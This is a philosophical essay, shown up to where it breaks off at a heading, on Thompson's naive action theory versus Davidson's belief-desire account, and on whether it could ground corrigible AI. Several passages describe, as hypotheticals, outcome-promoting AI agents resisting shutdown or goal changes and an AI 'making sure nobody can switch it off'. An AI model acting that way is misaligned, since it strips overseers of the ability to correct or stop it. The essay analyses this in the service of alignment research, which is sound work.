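# Michael Thompson's naive action theory, and whether an AI that acts this way would accept correction

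## Explaining an action by a desire or by a wider action

Naive action theory is Michael Thompson's account of intentional action in *Life and Action* (2008). It belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies how the things people do differ from the things that merely happen to them, and how reasons explain what people do. If someone asks a friend, "Why are you breaking those eggs?", the friend might answer "I'm making an omelette" or "I want an omelette". Either reply would satisfy most people, and few would notice which they got. The first explains breaking the eggs by a wider action, and the second explains it by a desire. Thompson argues that the first kind of explanation is more basic, and that philosophers who build their theories on the second have the order backwards.

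He calls the first kind naive explanation. It explains one action by another action in progress, in the form "I am doing A because I am doing B". A sophisticated explanation instead cites a want, an intention or some other mental state, as in "I am doing A because I want to do B". Thompson does not mean "naive" as a criticism. The blog post *Life and Action, again* (2009) quotes his description of sophisticated explanation as a movement "from inner to outer, from mind to world". A naive explanation involves no such movement, because A and B are both things the person is doing.

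Thompson rejects the idea that the naive answer is shorthand for an explanation by desire. Most readers will suspect that it is, since she is making an omelette because she wants one, and the want seems to explain why she is breaking the eggs. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, a set of lecture notes on the book, points out that Thompson himself grants how natural this thought is. Bianchin (2015), in *Intentions and Intentionality*, a critical paper, stresses that Thompson takes naive explanations to come first and sophisticated ones to depend on them, which is a stronger claim than that talk of wants can be translated into talk of actions without loss.

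### Anscombe's question

The "Why?" in the kitchen is the question Elizabeth Anscombe used in her 1957 book *Intention* to say what an intentional action is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* describes three uses of the idea of intention: people call an action intentional, they speak of the intention with which someone did it, and they speak of a person's intention for the future, which she may have before doing anything about it. Anscombe began with intentional action. She proposed that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting.

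Anscombe saw that she also had to explain which sense of "Why?" she meant. Defining it as the sense that asks for a reason for acting risks circularity, because a reader who is unsure what an intentional action is will be just as unsure what a reason for acting is. She gives the example of a person who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled". He has answered a "Why?" about something he did, but being startled was not his reason for knocking the cup over, and he had no other reason.

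So Anscombe also collected replies that reject the question "Why?", such as "I wasn't aware I was doing that". God and the Good Life's teaching page *Anscombe's Intention* gives the example of someone who hits another person's arm and protests that his hand just flinched, rejecting both the question and the blame. Someone who answers "No particular reason" accepts the question but has no reason to give, which is why Anscombe needed the words "if positive".

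Both of the egg-breaker's answers pass this test. In each, she accepts the question and gives a reason, so the test shows that she is breaking the eggs intentionally, but it leaves open whether the omelette-making or the wanting explains the action. If we keep asking why, the answers tend to name wider actions, each of which includes the last as a part. For example, she is making an omelette because she is getting breakfast ready. Thompson builds on this part-whole structure.

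### Beliefs and desires as causes

Six years after *Intention*, Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the paper from which most philosophers of action now start. He opened it by asking how a reason is related to an action when it explains the action by giving the agent's reason for it (*Reasons for Action*, 2011, abstract). He answered that a person's primary reason for an action always consists of a pro-attitude and a belief, and that this primary reason is a cause of the action (Speaks, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, 2004).

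A pro-attitude is any favourable disposition towards actions of a certain kind. Davidson often wrote "desire", but he meant to include everything from a passing urge to a sense of obligation. The belief connects the particular action with the kind. Someone who flips a switch, for example, favours actions that light up the room and believes that flipping this switch is one of them. The friend in the kitchen favours actions that will get her an omelette and believes that breaking these eggs will help her get one. According to the belief-desire theory, this pair of states both shows what made the action seem worth doing to the agent and causes the action.

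Davidson's claim that reasons are causes was controversial in 1963. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and he did more than anyone to overturn that consensus. The causal view is now so dominant that people often take it to be obviously true. In *Action and Rationalization*, Asarnow (2021) gives the current "standard story", on which actions are the movements of a creature's body that its mental states both cause and rationalize. To rationalize a movement is to show how it made sense to the agent. Asarnow defends this picture but finds the rationalizing condition notoriously obscure. Davidson also challenged anyone who denies that reasons are causes to say what distinguishes the reason a person acted on from a reason she merely had.

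Davidson's pro-attitudes are attitudes towards *actions* of some kind. Yet "I want an omelette" mentions no action, and one natural way to spell it out is as a wish that a certain state of the world should hold, with an omelette on the plate. Many philosophers understand desires this way, as attitudes to propositions, that is, to something's being the case. Hurley (2009), in a review of *Life and Action*, gives the stilted but accurate example "I want that I walk to school". Wanting something to be so differs from wanting to do something, although the two look very similar. A person who only wants it to be so that there is an omelette need not care whether she makes it, her neighbour makes it or it arrives by courier. Thompson's own examples of the sophisticated form mention the action ("I want to turn on the light"), and he argues that the propositional reading gets wants wrong. One can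 therefore accept Davidson's theory in its original form without accepting that every agent aims to bring about states of the world.

### The plan of *Life and Action*

The book has three parts, on life, action and practice. Thompson believes that moral philosophers have misunderstood the structure of all three concepts and that this has distorted their subject. Kawase notes in *Michael Thompson's 'Naive Action Theory'* that Anscombe's influence is strong in each part. The method, however, comes largely from Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic.

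Thompson's method is clearest in the part on life. In *The Representation of Life*, a version of that part, he goes through a college biology textbook's list of the signs of life, such as being highly organized, keeping stable and reproducing. He thinks no such list can explain what life is. A fresh corpse has presumably lost very little physical organization, and crystals, in their way, reproduce. He then asks how people describe a life-form, rather than what one is. They say things like "the domestic cat has four legs". A cat that has lost a leg does not refute this, and the sentence does not report an average either. Thompson holds that such judgments have their own logical form, and that a life-form just is the kind of thing one can describe in that form. He compares the shift to one that Frege noticed between "Philippa is wise" and "The wise are few". The two sentences look alike, but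 the first is about a person and the second is about a concept and how many things fall under it.

Part two applies the same treatment to action. A Davidsonian asks what must go on in someone's mind for her movement to count as an action, whereas Thompson asks what form an explanation of an action takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* places him among the opponents of psychologism, the view that one should first work out how the mind works and then base a theory of rationality on that. Frege had opposed psychologism in logic. The encyclopedia compares Thompson with Candace Vogler, who also follows Anscombe. Vogler begins with the structure of actions and derives the patterns of practical reasoning from it, while Thompson begins with inferences that people already know how to make, such as "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette",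 and derives an account of action from them. On this approach, an intentional action is the sort of thing that can appear on either side of that "because".

The third part is about practices, meaning shared and continuing ways of acting that have their own standards. Promising is the main example. Theorists who justify promising by its benefits struggle to say why anyone should keep a promise when breaking it would do more good. Thompson suggests that the practice supplies a standard for the individual act, much as a life-form supplies a standard for an individual cat. Hurley greatly admires the book but finds this part far more schematic than the one on action. He also worries that vicious practices supply standards too.

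Showing that people explain actions by wider actions does not show that the form of the explanation reveals what an action is. A Davidsonian can accept every naive explanation as true and add that each is true *because of* the beliefs and desires behind it. The kitchen exchange alone cannot settle this, so Thompson needs arguments for the priority of the naive form.

### Why the contrast matters for AI

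In *Life and Action*, Thompson argues with other moral philosophers and philosophers of action, and none of the book's eleven chapters is about artificial intelligence. Others have connected his work to AI. Peli Grietzer (2026), in *After Orthogonality*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argues that rational people do not direct their actions at final goals and that AI systems should not either. On his view, a rational action belongs to a practice in roughly the way a note belongs to a melody, and he associates this way of thinking with Thompson and the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

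Grietzer and others hope to avoid outcome promotion. An agent promotes outcomes when it chooses actions by how much they raise the chance or amount of some state of the world, regardless of who brings that state about or how. A kitchen robot of this type would rank breaking eggs, ordering in and stealing an omelette from next door by how likely each was to put an omelette on the table.

Grietzer gives a semi-formal definition of what he calls a consequentialist agent, which comes close to the same thing. Suppose an agent considering an action *c* calculates expected utility, using a function that gives a value to each complete history of the world *w*. The agent is a consequentialist if that value hardly depends on whether it does *c* in *w*, with everything else about *w*, including the consequences, held fixed. Grietzer admits that this is no strict formal boundary, because one can rewrite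 any policy as maximizing some utility function, such as one that gives the highest score to whatever the agent in fact does. Finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour therefore tells us little, and we have to know what the agent's deliberation responds to.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its overseers stop, correct or modify it, without obstructing or manipulating them. It is valuable mainly because developers are likely to get things wrong the first time. Grietzer reports wide agreement that later work on alignment is much more likely to succeed if early AI systems with some strategic awareness are corrigible.

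Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and goals that stay unchanged. For example, a system that cooks and a system that proves theorems both need to stay switched on to do their work. A given system may be too limited to see such a reason or to act on it. The thesis is also supposed to explain how outcome promotion undermines corrigibility: an agent that promotes almost any outcome will have reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, since either would make the outcome less likely.

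The same two explanations could apply to a robot breaking eggs. If it breaks them because it wants there to be an omelette, it will still have that want after a person tells it to stop, and so a reason to get around her. If it breaks them because it is making an omelette, and she ends the omelette-making, its reason for breaking eggs seems to go too. This is why Thompson's theory appeals to anyone who wants AI systems to accept correction.

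Thompson claims that naive explanation is the basic way to explain an action. The hope about AI needs a further claim, that the wider actions an agent is engaged in could fix what it chooses and set limits on it. We might call such an agent an agent of Thompson's form. Even if Thompson is right about explanation, it does not follow that there could be one. A robot might truthfully explain its every movement by saying that it is making an omelette, and still select each movement by calculating how likely it is to lead to an omelette. Thompson does not try to rule this out. Hurley explains that Thompson places action in what Wilfrid Sellars called the manifest image, the common-sense world in which people deliberate, rather than in the scientific image of atoms and neural firings. An engineer who trains an AI system has to deal with the machinery, and she could accept everything in *Life and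 Action* without knowing what machinery to build.

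## Thompson's account: doing A because one is doing B

Thompson's account concerns how a person's actions fit together, whatever mechanism produces them. In his examples, someone is pulling a cord because she is starting an engine, laying bricks because she is building a monument, or writing the letter "a" because she is writing the word "action".

The explaining action, B, must still be in progress. The friend in the kitchen is breaking eggs because she *is making* an omelette, and afterwards we can say that she broke them because she *was making* one. We would not say that she broke them because she *made* one, unless we were giving another kind of explanation. Even if the phone rings and she never finishes the omelette, it will still be true that she broke the eggs because she was making one. Hurley quotes Thompson's view that to explain an action is to locate it in a "developing process".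 Thompson draws conclusions about wanting and intending from this point of grammar.

A is also typically a part of B. Zheng (2021), in *A New Kind of Action Explanation and The Life of Complex Action*, quotes Thompson's description of the explained action as a "part, phase or 'moment'" of the other. Philosophers of action have often preferred cases in which A and B are one action under two descriptions, as when someone turns on a light by flipping a switch. Another such case is Anscombe's best-known example, in which a man moves his arm up and down and in doing so works a pump, sends water up to a house and poisons the people in it. But breaking the eggs cannot be the same action as making the omelette, because the friend finishes breaking the eggs well before the omelette is made. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity* (2013), points out that Thompson faults Anscombe for speaking of many descriptions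 of the same action where some of them fit only a part of it.

### From one egg to dinner

Suppose that the friend is now cooking dinner, and that dinner is an omelette and a salad. Her actions form a tree:

- cooking dinner
  - making an omelette
    - breaking the eggs
      - cracking the first egg
        - tapping it on the rim of the bowl
        - pulling the shell apart
      - cracking the second egg
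    - beating the eggs
    - heating the butter
    - frying the mixture
  - making a salad

We move up the tree by asking "Why?". She is tapping the egg on the bowl because she is cracking it. She is cracking it because she is breaking the eggs for an omelette, and she is making the omelette because she is cooking dinner. We move down by asking "How?". She is cooking dinner by making an omelette and a salad, and she is making the omelette by breaking some eggs, beating them and so on. Every action in the middle of the tree explains the actions below it and is explained by the one above. We can also skip levels, since "I'm tapping this egg because I'm cooking dinner" is true, though odd to say.

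The wider action affects how a person does the narrower one. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, gives the example of someone walking to his department for a meeting. The walk is going well as a walk to the department, since he is neither stumbling nor heading the wrong way, but badly as a way of getting to the meeting, because he is late and ought to run. Similarly, a cook has to be careful not to break the yolks when frying eggs, but not when making an omelette. An agent of Thompson's form would need something like this, because the wider action here shapes what a person does as well as how she explains it. However, Small attributes this influence to the person's practical thought. The man adjusts his pace because he has a plan for getting to the meeting and can tell how the walk is contributing to it. So the example does not show whether a wider action could guide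 an agent that had no further interest in the result.

In some naive explanations, A is not a part of B. In "The Progress of the Deed" (2018), which Kawase discusses, Anton Ford considers someone who is making an omelette because he is making breakfast, where the omelette is the whole breakfast. Making the omelette is *how* he is making breakfast today, not a stage of it, and Ford says the two are related as species to genus. Kawase thinks this could seriously damage Thompson's account. When A is a part of B, it is easy to see why B has to be in progress, since the whole is unfinished while the agent is doing the part. The omelette and the breakfast are finished together, yet people still say "because I was making breakfast" and not "because I made breakfast". Kawase suggests that speakers carry over the wording that suits parts and wholes. That is plausible, but it is a little awkward for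 Thompson, who hopes to learn the structure of action from the form of its explanations and must admit that the same form can cover two structures.

### What makes an action intentional

Anscombe's "Why?" picks out intentional actions by how we explain them. Thompson instead picks them out by what they explain. In the notation used here, his definition is:

B is intentional if and only if there is some A, other than B, that the agent did because she was doing B.

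For instance, the friend broke eggs because she was making an omelette, so she made the omelette intentionally. The "because" must give the person's reason. A man who trips on the stairs may throw out his hands because he is falling, but he does not throw them out in order to fall, so this does not make his fall intentional. Thompson relies throughout on our understanding of this "because", and Davidson's followers want to know what it consists in.

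The definition applies to an action under a description. Suppose the friend, without knowing it, is using up her flatmate's last egg. She taps the egg on the bowl because she is cracking it, but there is nothing she does because she is using up his last egg. She therefore cracks the egg intentionally but does not intentionally use up his last egg, which is the result most people would want.

Thompson defines an intentional action by the narrower actions it explains, which may seem strange because we usually make sense of people by finding their larger purposes. One advantage of his definition is that not every action needs a wider one to explain it. The blog post *Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* (2011) observes that he claims only that every action explains narrower ones. Someone might make an omelette for no particular reason and still be making it intentionally. Speaks notes that Thompson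 comes close to presenting his definition as an account of what intentional action is, but does not quite do so.

### Infinitely many actions

As Speaks explains, the definition implies that anyone who does one thing intentionally does infinitely many, and Thompson accepts this. Suppose that the friend is cracking an egg intentionally. By the definition, she does something else because she is cracking it, such as tapping it on the bowl. She therefore taps it for a reason, and whatever a person does for a reason she does intentionally. The definition then applies to the tapping, so she must also do something because she is tapping the egg, and the same holds for that action and each one after it. If each action is a smaller part of the one before, the series can never loop back to an earlier action, since a part of a part of the tapping cannot be the whole tapping, and so the series is infinite.

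Thompson also argues for this independently of the definition. Suppose a man intentionally pushes a stone along a path from α to ω. He must also push it to β, a point about halfway along, and as he sets off he could say "I am pushing it to β" as truly as "I am pushing it to ω". Thompson finds it hard to see how the man could intentionally push the stone to ω along that very path without also intentionally pushing it to β. Mentioning β would usually be odd, but if a curtain hid the second half of the path, a bystander might well ask why the man was pushing the stone to β. He could properly reply that he was pushing it to ω. That reply is a naive explanation, in which the push to β is A and the push to ω is B.

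The same reasoning applies to γ, the point halfway to β, and to the point halfway to γ. After *n* halvings, the first stretch is 1/2ⁿ of the path. On a path one metre long, ten halvings leave a first stretch of about a millimetre, and some stretch always remains, however many halvings there are. Thompson adds that any intentional bodily movement takes a limb from one position to another, and he conjectures that whenever someone intentionally moves something somewhere, an initial segment of the movement is itself an intentional movement. On this view, the friend first brought the egg halfway to the rim because she was bringing it to the rim, so tapping the egg on the bowl was not the bottom of the tree.

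Small argues that the reasoning does not depend on movement. If someone waits for a bus from noon until it comes at 12:07, then by 12:02 he has waited until 12:02, and by Thompson's reasoning he did so intentionally, because he was waiting for the bus. Small and others conclude that the argument depends on time, in which case it should cover every intentional action that takes time.

### Whether anyone could intend so much

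One objection is that nobody has infinitely many things in mind. Thompson thinks that people who object this way assume a person does something intentionally only if its description figures in an "occurrent thought", one she is having at the time. He asks why becoming skilled at moving something along a path should stop the shorter movements from being intentional. This is a good reply for ordinary skills. A fluent pianist no longer thinks about each finger as a beginner does, but we would hardly say she has stopped playing the notes intentionally.

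The reply is less convincing for the thousandth halving. A pianist can usually tell you which note she is playing if you stop her, but nobody could pick out a stretch of path too short to see. Kawase accepts that such tiny movements can make sense in light of the larger one, but thinks it confusing to call them intentional and proposes "reasonable" instead. Speaks has a related worry. Thompson holds that anyone who does something intentionally also intends and wants to do it, so the infinitely many actions seem to bring infinitely many intentions and wants. That would be absurd if each want were a separate item in the mind, but Thompson has other reasons for denying that wants are like that.

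Hornsby has a better objection, which does not require the person to be thinking about every movement. It concerns a point δ chosen at random on the stone's path. If someone had told Thompson at the start to push the stone to δ, he would have had to find out where δ was. He did not need to know this to push the stone to ω, which he presumably thought of as somewhere like "next to the front door". Hornsby concludes that he did not push the stone to δ intentionally. Kieran Setiya similarly argues that Thompson foresaw that the stone would pass through β but did not care whether it did, and that pushing it there was not his means of getting it to ω.

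Small replies that much depends on how we describe the point. If β is the spot where somebody died, we need not claim that Thompson intentionally pushed the stone to the spot where somebody died, since he may not have known that anyone died there. But "the halfway point" is a description that comes with the task of pushing the stone to ω. Passing the halfway point also doesn't look much like a side effect. The noise of a gun is a side effect of firing it, and a silencer can reduce the noise, but no device would let a person cover a distance without covering half of it.

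I think Small's reply answers Setiya better than it supports Thompson, for a reason Small himself gives. It helps someone who does not know how to make an omelette to hear that one starts by breaking some eggs, but not that one does some of the omelette-making and then does the rest. Telling someone to push a stone to ω by first pushing it halfway is more like the second piece of advice. Ford distinguishes the *phases* of an action, the successive stages of its development, which one can divide without limit, from its *parts*, the actions that the agent performs during those phases. According to Zheng, Ford criticizes Thompson for conflating the two. The halfway argument does show that a push has endlessly many phases, but Thompson needs each phase to be a part as well, something that the agent does for the sake of the whole, and that is much less clear.

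Hornsby herself thinks a person can be engaged in one continuous activity without performing a series of ever smaller actions. She imagines a film of a man called Jones buttering toast. We can stop the film wherever we like, and any stretch of it contains countless shorter stretches, but Jones is not doing something different in each of them, because he is just buttering toast throughout. Similarly, we can mark off any number of volumes within a bottle of liquid, but the bottle does not contain that many things.

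Hornsby also describes a runner, Clare, who sets out with no particular distance in mind. After a quarter of a mile, Clare notices distance markers beside the track, decides to run a mile, and does. Hornsby says Clare ran a mile intentionally but did not run the first stretch *because* she was running a mile. This is a counterexample to Thompson's conjecture about initial segments, but it is consistent with his definition, since Clare did run the later stretches because she was running a mile.

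### Basic actions

Most of Thompson's opponents on this point believe in basic actions. Kelley, in *How to perform a nonbasic action*, describes these as things we do "just like that", without taking any means, such as raising an arm or wiggling a finger. Voting is nonbasic if one votes by raising an arm. Davidson limited basic actions to bodily movements, while others include skills a person has mastered, such as tying a shoelace. Anscombe also recognized a lower limit to intentional action. In her example of the man at the pump, the series of intentional actions stops at the movement of his arm. He also flexes his muscles, but he cannot say how he does it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she called activity at this level "preintentional".

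The main argument for basic actions is a regress about knowledge, which Small states clearly. Knowing that a Gibson is a martini with a cocktail onion in it helps me make one only if I know how to mix a martini. If I know how to mix a martini only by doing other things, I must know how to do those too. At some point I must know how to do something directly, or I could never act on any of this knowledge. Small argues that even someone with infinitely many pieces of such knowledge would still need one she could use without the others.

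Douglas Lavin argues against basic action in "Must There Be Basic Action?" (2013). His main target is the causal theory of action, which particularly needs it. On that theory, an intention causes a bodily movement, and at some point the agent's reasoning ends and the body does the rest. Lavin argues that a movement with no means and ends inside it would not be an action at all. Small develops this idea with the shoelace example. If a woman decides to tie her laces and her fingers then move without any further reasoning on her part, she can find out what they are doing only by watching them, or perhaps by remembering how it goes, even though this is supposed to be what she does most directly.

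Still, Lavin agrees that the regress about knowledge has to stop. He thinks it stops at simple skills, but that a person using such a skill takes particular means on each occasion. A skier may know no general procedure for turning left, but on this slope she has to turn somewhere and somehow, and she picks one line down over a steeper one. Small concludes that we should separate two ideas that usually go together under the name "basic action". The first is doing something without relying on knowledge of how to do it by doing something else, which the regress shows we must be able to do. The second is an action with no means-end structure, which the regress does not require. Thompson can therefore accept that people perform basic actions in the first sense and still hold that everything they do has parts.

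Small is not satisfied with Lavin's version, however. If all the means come from the slope and the surroundings, and none from the skill itself, he cannot see how skiing from here to there would differ, for the agent, from walking there. He proposes that skill, like deliberation, has a means-end structure, but of a different kind.

An intentional action without parts would be a counterexample to Thompson's definition. The blog post mentions two candidates from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, blinking and reading a stop sign at a glance, and suggests that Thompson could question whether these are intentional. But suppose I wink at you to show you that I am joking. I have a reason for winking, so Anscombe's "Why?" applies. If I do nothing else because I am winking, Thompson has to say that I am not winking intentionally, which seems wrong. We could amend the definition so that an action is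 intentional if it either explains another action or is explained by one. That would include the wink, but it would still exclude wiggling a finger for no reason, if wiggling a finger has no parts.

So one can give up the infinite series only by changing the definition, but one can keep nearly all of the tree. Candace Vogler does roughly this. She treats an action as a series of steps towards a stopping point, so someone who obsessively goes on chopping nuts after finishing a salad is acting irrationally. She allows that there may be "atomic" actions with no further actions as parts, although she thinks that almost every action we care about has some. The question about AI does not depend on the infinite series either. Even if a robot's actions came down to single motor commands, it could still issue each command because it was making an omelette.

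### Buying the eggs

The friend had to buy the eggs before she could break them. If you had asked her in the shop what she was doing, she might have said "I'm making an omelette". Yet buying eggs is not part of making an omelette, and a recipe would not include it. Zheng points to a passage in which Thompson recognizes such cases, allowing that a person may do A in preparation for B, as when she puts on her shoes because she is walking to school. Vogler makes the same distinction in her own terms, calling chopping the nuts a part of making the salad and buying the cress a means to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

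Preparatory actions pose some difficulty for the account. I said that B must be in progress, but the woman in the shop has not broken an egg. If her daughter rang to ask whether she was making the omelette yet, she would say no. People do use "I'm making an omelette" loosely, to cover everything from shopping to cooking, and Thompson believes that phrases like "I'm going to" exist partly to mark how far along we are. On the loose use, naive explanations of preparatory actions are true. But the part-whole structure can no longer be what makes them explanatory, since buying the eggs is not part of what explains it.

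The blog post raises a similar objection. "I'm going to Chicago because I'm going to Evanston" fits Thompson's account well, since the flight to Chicago is part of the longer journey. "I'm going to Chicago to visit my friend" does not, because the visit begins only when the journey is over. A Davidsonian can easily explain it by saying that the traveller wants to see his friend and believes that going to Chicago is a way of doing so. Thompson can reply that the trip is preparatory, and "I'm going to Chicago because I'm visiting a friend" does sound natural. In the post's other example, which is harder for Thompson, a man says that he is going to the hospital because his throat hurts, and a sore throat is not an action. One could say that he is going because he is getting his throat treated, but then the pain seems to explain why he is getting it treated.

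The difference between parts and preparations also matters for AI. What omelettes are and how people make them largely settle what counts as part of making one, but they don't limit what counts as preparation. Preparation might include earning money for eggs, hoarding eggs in case the shop runs out or, if the cook is an AI, making sure that nobody can switch it off. An AI system that did only what was part of its task would have far fewer ways to cause trouble than one that also prepared for it. It would also be much less useful, because someone else would have to do the preparation, such as buying the eggs.

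### How the parts explain one another

The explanations so far have appealed to the whole action or to something it prepares for, but Ford and Zheng also consider how the parts of a single action are related. Ford calls these parts partners, because together they get the whole done. Some partners have to happen at different times, as breaking the eggs comes before mixing them. Others are simultaneous, like beating the eggs while adding the milk, and some of these continuously keep each other going. When one part prepares for another, we can explain the earlier part by the later: "I'm breaking an egg because I'm mixing a batter." Zheng distinguishes this from an explanation by the wider action, though the two sound alike. The cook who is breaking the eggs is already making some of the omelette, but she is not yet mixing any of the batter.

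Zheng adds explanations in which the agent cites a step already completed. A builder might say "I'm laying bricks because I've laid the foundation". The foundation is already there, so he isn't laying bricks in order to lay it. Zheng argues that the builder's reply answers a different "Why?" from Anscombe's. The person asking knows that he is building a house and wants to know why he is laying bricks *now*. Perhaps she is an apprentice learning the order of the work, or a more experienced builder who thinks he has got the order wrong.

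A builder who says that he is laying bricks because he has laid the foundation means only that he has reached the stage at which one lays bricks. His reply differs from two others that also mention the past. If a man says that he is killing someone because "he killed my father", he gives a motive, and there is no further purpose to ask about. The builder can still be asked why he laid the foundation, and he will say that he is building a house. He is also not reasoning that he has come too far to give up.

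All of this depends on a wider action. Someone who breaks two eggs for no reason, and later happens to mix them with milk, cannot explain the mixing by saying that she has broken the eggs. Zheng's explanations are therefore compatible with Thompson's. They show that the wider action also settles the order in which the agent does things, though it may settle this only in part. The cook must break the eggs, then mix them, then fry them in a hot pan, but she can heat the pan at any point before she fries.

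## Why Thompson holds that wants and intentions are not attitudes to outcomes

A Davidsonian explains each thing the cook does by saying that she wants an omelette. Thompson agrees that she wants to make one, but he denies that this want is a state of mind separate from making the omelette and aimed at an outcome. The blog post *Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* quotes his call for "a complete break" with the idea that wants are states at all. If he is right, we can explain an action by what someone wants without mentioning any state of the world that she desires.

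### Four verbs and sixteen explanations

Thompson begins with four things a person might say: that she is making an omelette, is trying to make one, intends to make one or wants to make one. Speaks explains that each of the four can go on either side of "because", which gives sixteen forms of explanation.

| What she explains | What explains it |
|---|---|
| I am breaking the eggs | because I am making an omelette |
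| I am trying to break the eggs | because I am trying to make an omelette |
| I intend to break the eggs | because I intend to make an omelette |
| I want to break the eggs | because I want to make an omelette |

A naive explanation explains one action by another, as in "I'm breaking the eggs because I'm making an omelette." Davidson's followers prefer to explain the action by a want: "I'm breaking the eggs because I want to make an omelette." But people also say "I want to break the eggs because I'm making an omelette", which explains a want by an action. That is awkward for anyone who thinks that explanations of action always run from the mind to the world.

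Thompson holds that each sentence entails those below it in its column and none of those above. Someone who is intentionally making an omelette is trying to make one, someone who is trying to make one intends to, and someone who intends to make one wants to. But a person might spend weeks wanting to make an omelette without intending to, intend to make one on Sunday without yet trying, or try today but not be making one because the eggs are rotten.

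Philosophers have questioned two of these steps. If intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, a person can try without intending. A novice may try to toss an omelette while fairly sure she will drop it. Thompson replies that "intend" is ambiguous and has one good sense that doesn't imply this belief. Speaks suggests that some people would use "decided to" for this sense, and the novice has certainly decided to toss the omelette.

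The other disputed step is the inference from intending to do something to wanting to do it, which Thompson calls "the most certain" of all. Yet people intend to do many things they do not want to do, such as going to the dentist. Thompson again replies that there is an ambiguity, this time in "want", since a person can say without contradicting herself that she wants to do what she ought to do and not what she wants to do. Hurley is not convinced, because of weakness of will. Someone who gives in to an urge to smoke intends to smoke, but it is far from clear that she wants to, even in Thompson's preferred sense of "want".

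A Davidsonian cannot easily raise this objection, because Davidson used "desire" just as broadly. But such a broad sense of "want" makes it harder to explain actions by wants. If intending to go to the dentist is enough to count as wanting to go, a person's wanting to go can hardly be what led her to intend it.

Thompson's opponents can also use the entailments. If everyone who is making an omelette wants to make one, then the agent has a want whenever a naive explanation is true, and still has one when the attempt fails and the naive explanation is false. Thompson therefore has to say what sort of thing a want is.

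### Under way and complete

His answer depends on a point of grammar. Tense marks when something happens. Aspect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) explains, concerns an action's internal structure, such as whether it is complete or still going on. "John walked to school" and "John was walking to school" are both in the past tense, but the first is perfective and the second imperfective. If John walked to school, then at some point he was walking there, but he may have been walking there and never have arrived. Thompson suggests that somebody might have gunned him down, aliens might have kidnapped him, or he might still be on his way. Similarly, "I made a salad" entails that there was a salad at some point, but "I was making a salad" does not.

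Thompson thinks this difference between an event's being under way and its being complete is essential to how people ordinarily think about events. Someone who says "I'm walking to school" is talking about more than the present moment, because she is on her way somewhere. But if a car hits her at the corner and she never gets there, her remark was still true when she made it.

The gap between doing something and having done it appears only with actions that have a built-in end point. Zucchi (2021), in *Progressive*, points out that Mozart could be finishing the Requiem without ever having finished it, whereas if he was walking, he walked. So Thompson's contrast fits making an omelette or walking to school better than strolling or listening to the radio, which a person can stop at any time without leaving anything unfinished.

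In English, a person can use the present tense to describe what she is doing only as under way. By the time she has completed it, the action is in the past. For example, "I'm walking to school" describes a current walk, but "I walk to school" describes a habit.

Some descriptions have only one past-tense form. John was taller than six feet, but nobody would say that he "was being taller than six feet". Thompson calls phrases like "be taller than six feet" state-descriptions. He calls phrases like "walk to school" event-descriptions, which have two past-tense forms, "walked to school" and "was walking to school". Believing goes with being tall, since "I was believing that it was raining" is barely English.

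### Wanting to do something

Belief is the standard example of an attitude to a proposition. If Abe believes that arithmetic is incomplete, the words after "that" express something true or false. Thompson contrasts belief with wanting and intending, as Speaks (2009) explains in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*. People want *to eat* some ice cream and intend *to go* to the store, but we can't say that someone believes *to eat* some ice cream. "To go to the store" names something to do, and it is neither true nor false.

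This is not yet much of an argument, because "I intend to walk to school" might just be the idiomatic way of saying that I intend a certain proposition to be true. So Thompson asks which proposition that would be. Speaks goes through the candidates:

- "I intend that I walk to school." This sounds like an intention to form a habit, but the speaker has one particular walk in mind.
- "I intend that I am walking to school." She could fulfil this intention by setting off, and need not care whether she gets there.
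- "I intend that I walked to school." The walk is now in the past, where nobody can intend anything.
- "I intend that I will have walked to school." This at least concerns a complete walk in the future, and it is the hardest to dismiss. But it looks back on the walk from some later time, whereas she is thinking of walking.

Thompson concludes that "want" and "intend" are properly followed by an event-description, a phrase for something that can be under way or complete.

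"I want an omelette" seems to be a counterexample, since it mentions no action. According to Kawase, Thompson thinks that either "want" means something different when a noun follows it or part of the sentence's meaning is unstated, and he chooses the second explanation. A customer who wants an omelette presumably wants to eat it.

One of Speaks's examples reveals a weakness in the argument about propositions. A football fan might say his strongest desire is that Notre Dame win another national title before he dies. He says "win" and not "wins", and nobody would think he was hoping for a habit. English has a special verb form for wishes and demands, so "I intend that I walk to school" may be clumsy without having the wrong meaning. Thompson could answer that nobody can believe or assert "Notre Dame win another title", so the fan's desire still differs from a belief. But that difference would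 not show that the fan wants to *do* anything.

A more general doubt is how much we can learn about action from grammar. Bianchin notes that Thompson allows for languages that mark aspect in different ways, as long as speakers of all of them draw the underlying distinction. For example, Kawase points out that the Japanese for "walked" can also mean "was walking", although Japanese speakers can tell the two apart by other means. Kawase is more worried about which grammatical differences are supposed to matter. English verbs take an "s" after "she" but not after "I", and it is hard to say in advance why we should learn nothing about action from this when we learn so much from aspect. Kawase proposes treating aspect as something that linguists discover by ordinary research, which philosophers can then use as evidence. The blog post complains more bluntly that one can derive whatever theory one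 wants from grammar.

People who take aspect seriously may still disagree about what it shows. In *Processes, events & the imperfective paradox*, Bar-Asher Siegal and Nadathur (2025) ask whether "Henrietta was crossing the street" and "Henrietta crossed the street" refer to different kinds of thing. On a view they associate with the philosopher Helen Steward, the first describes a process, which is fully present at every moment and has no parts spread out in time. The second describes an event, which does have such parts. Thompson could not easily accept this view, because in his explanations breaking the eggs is part of something that is still under way.

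### "Imperfective inexistence"

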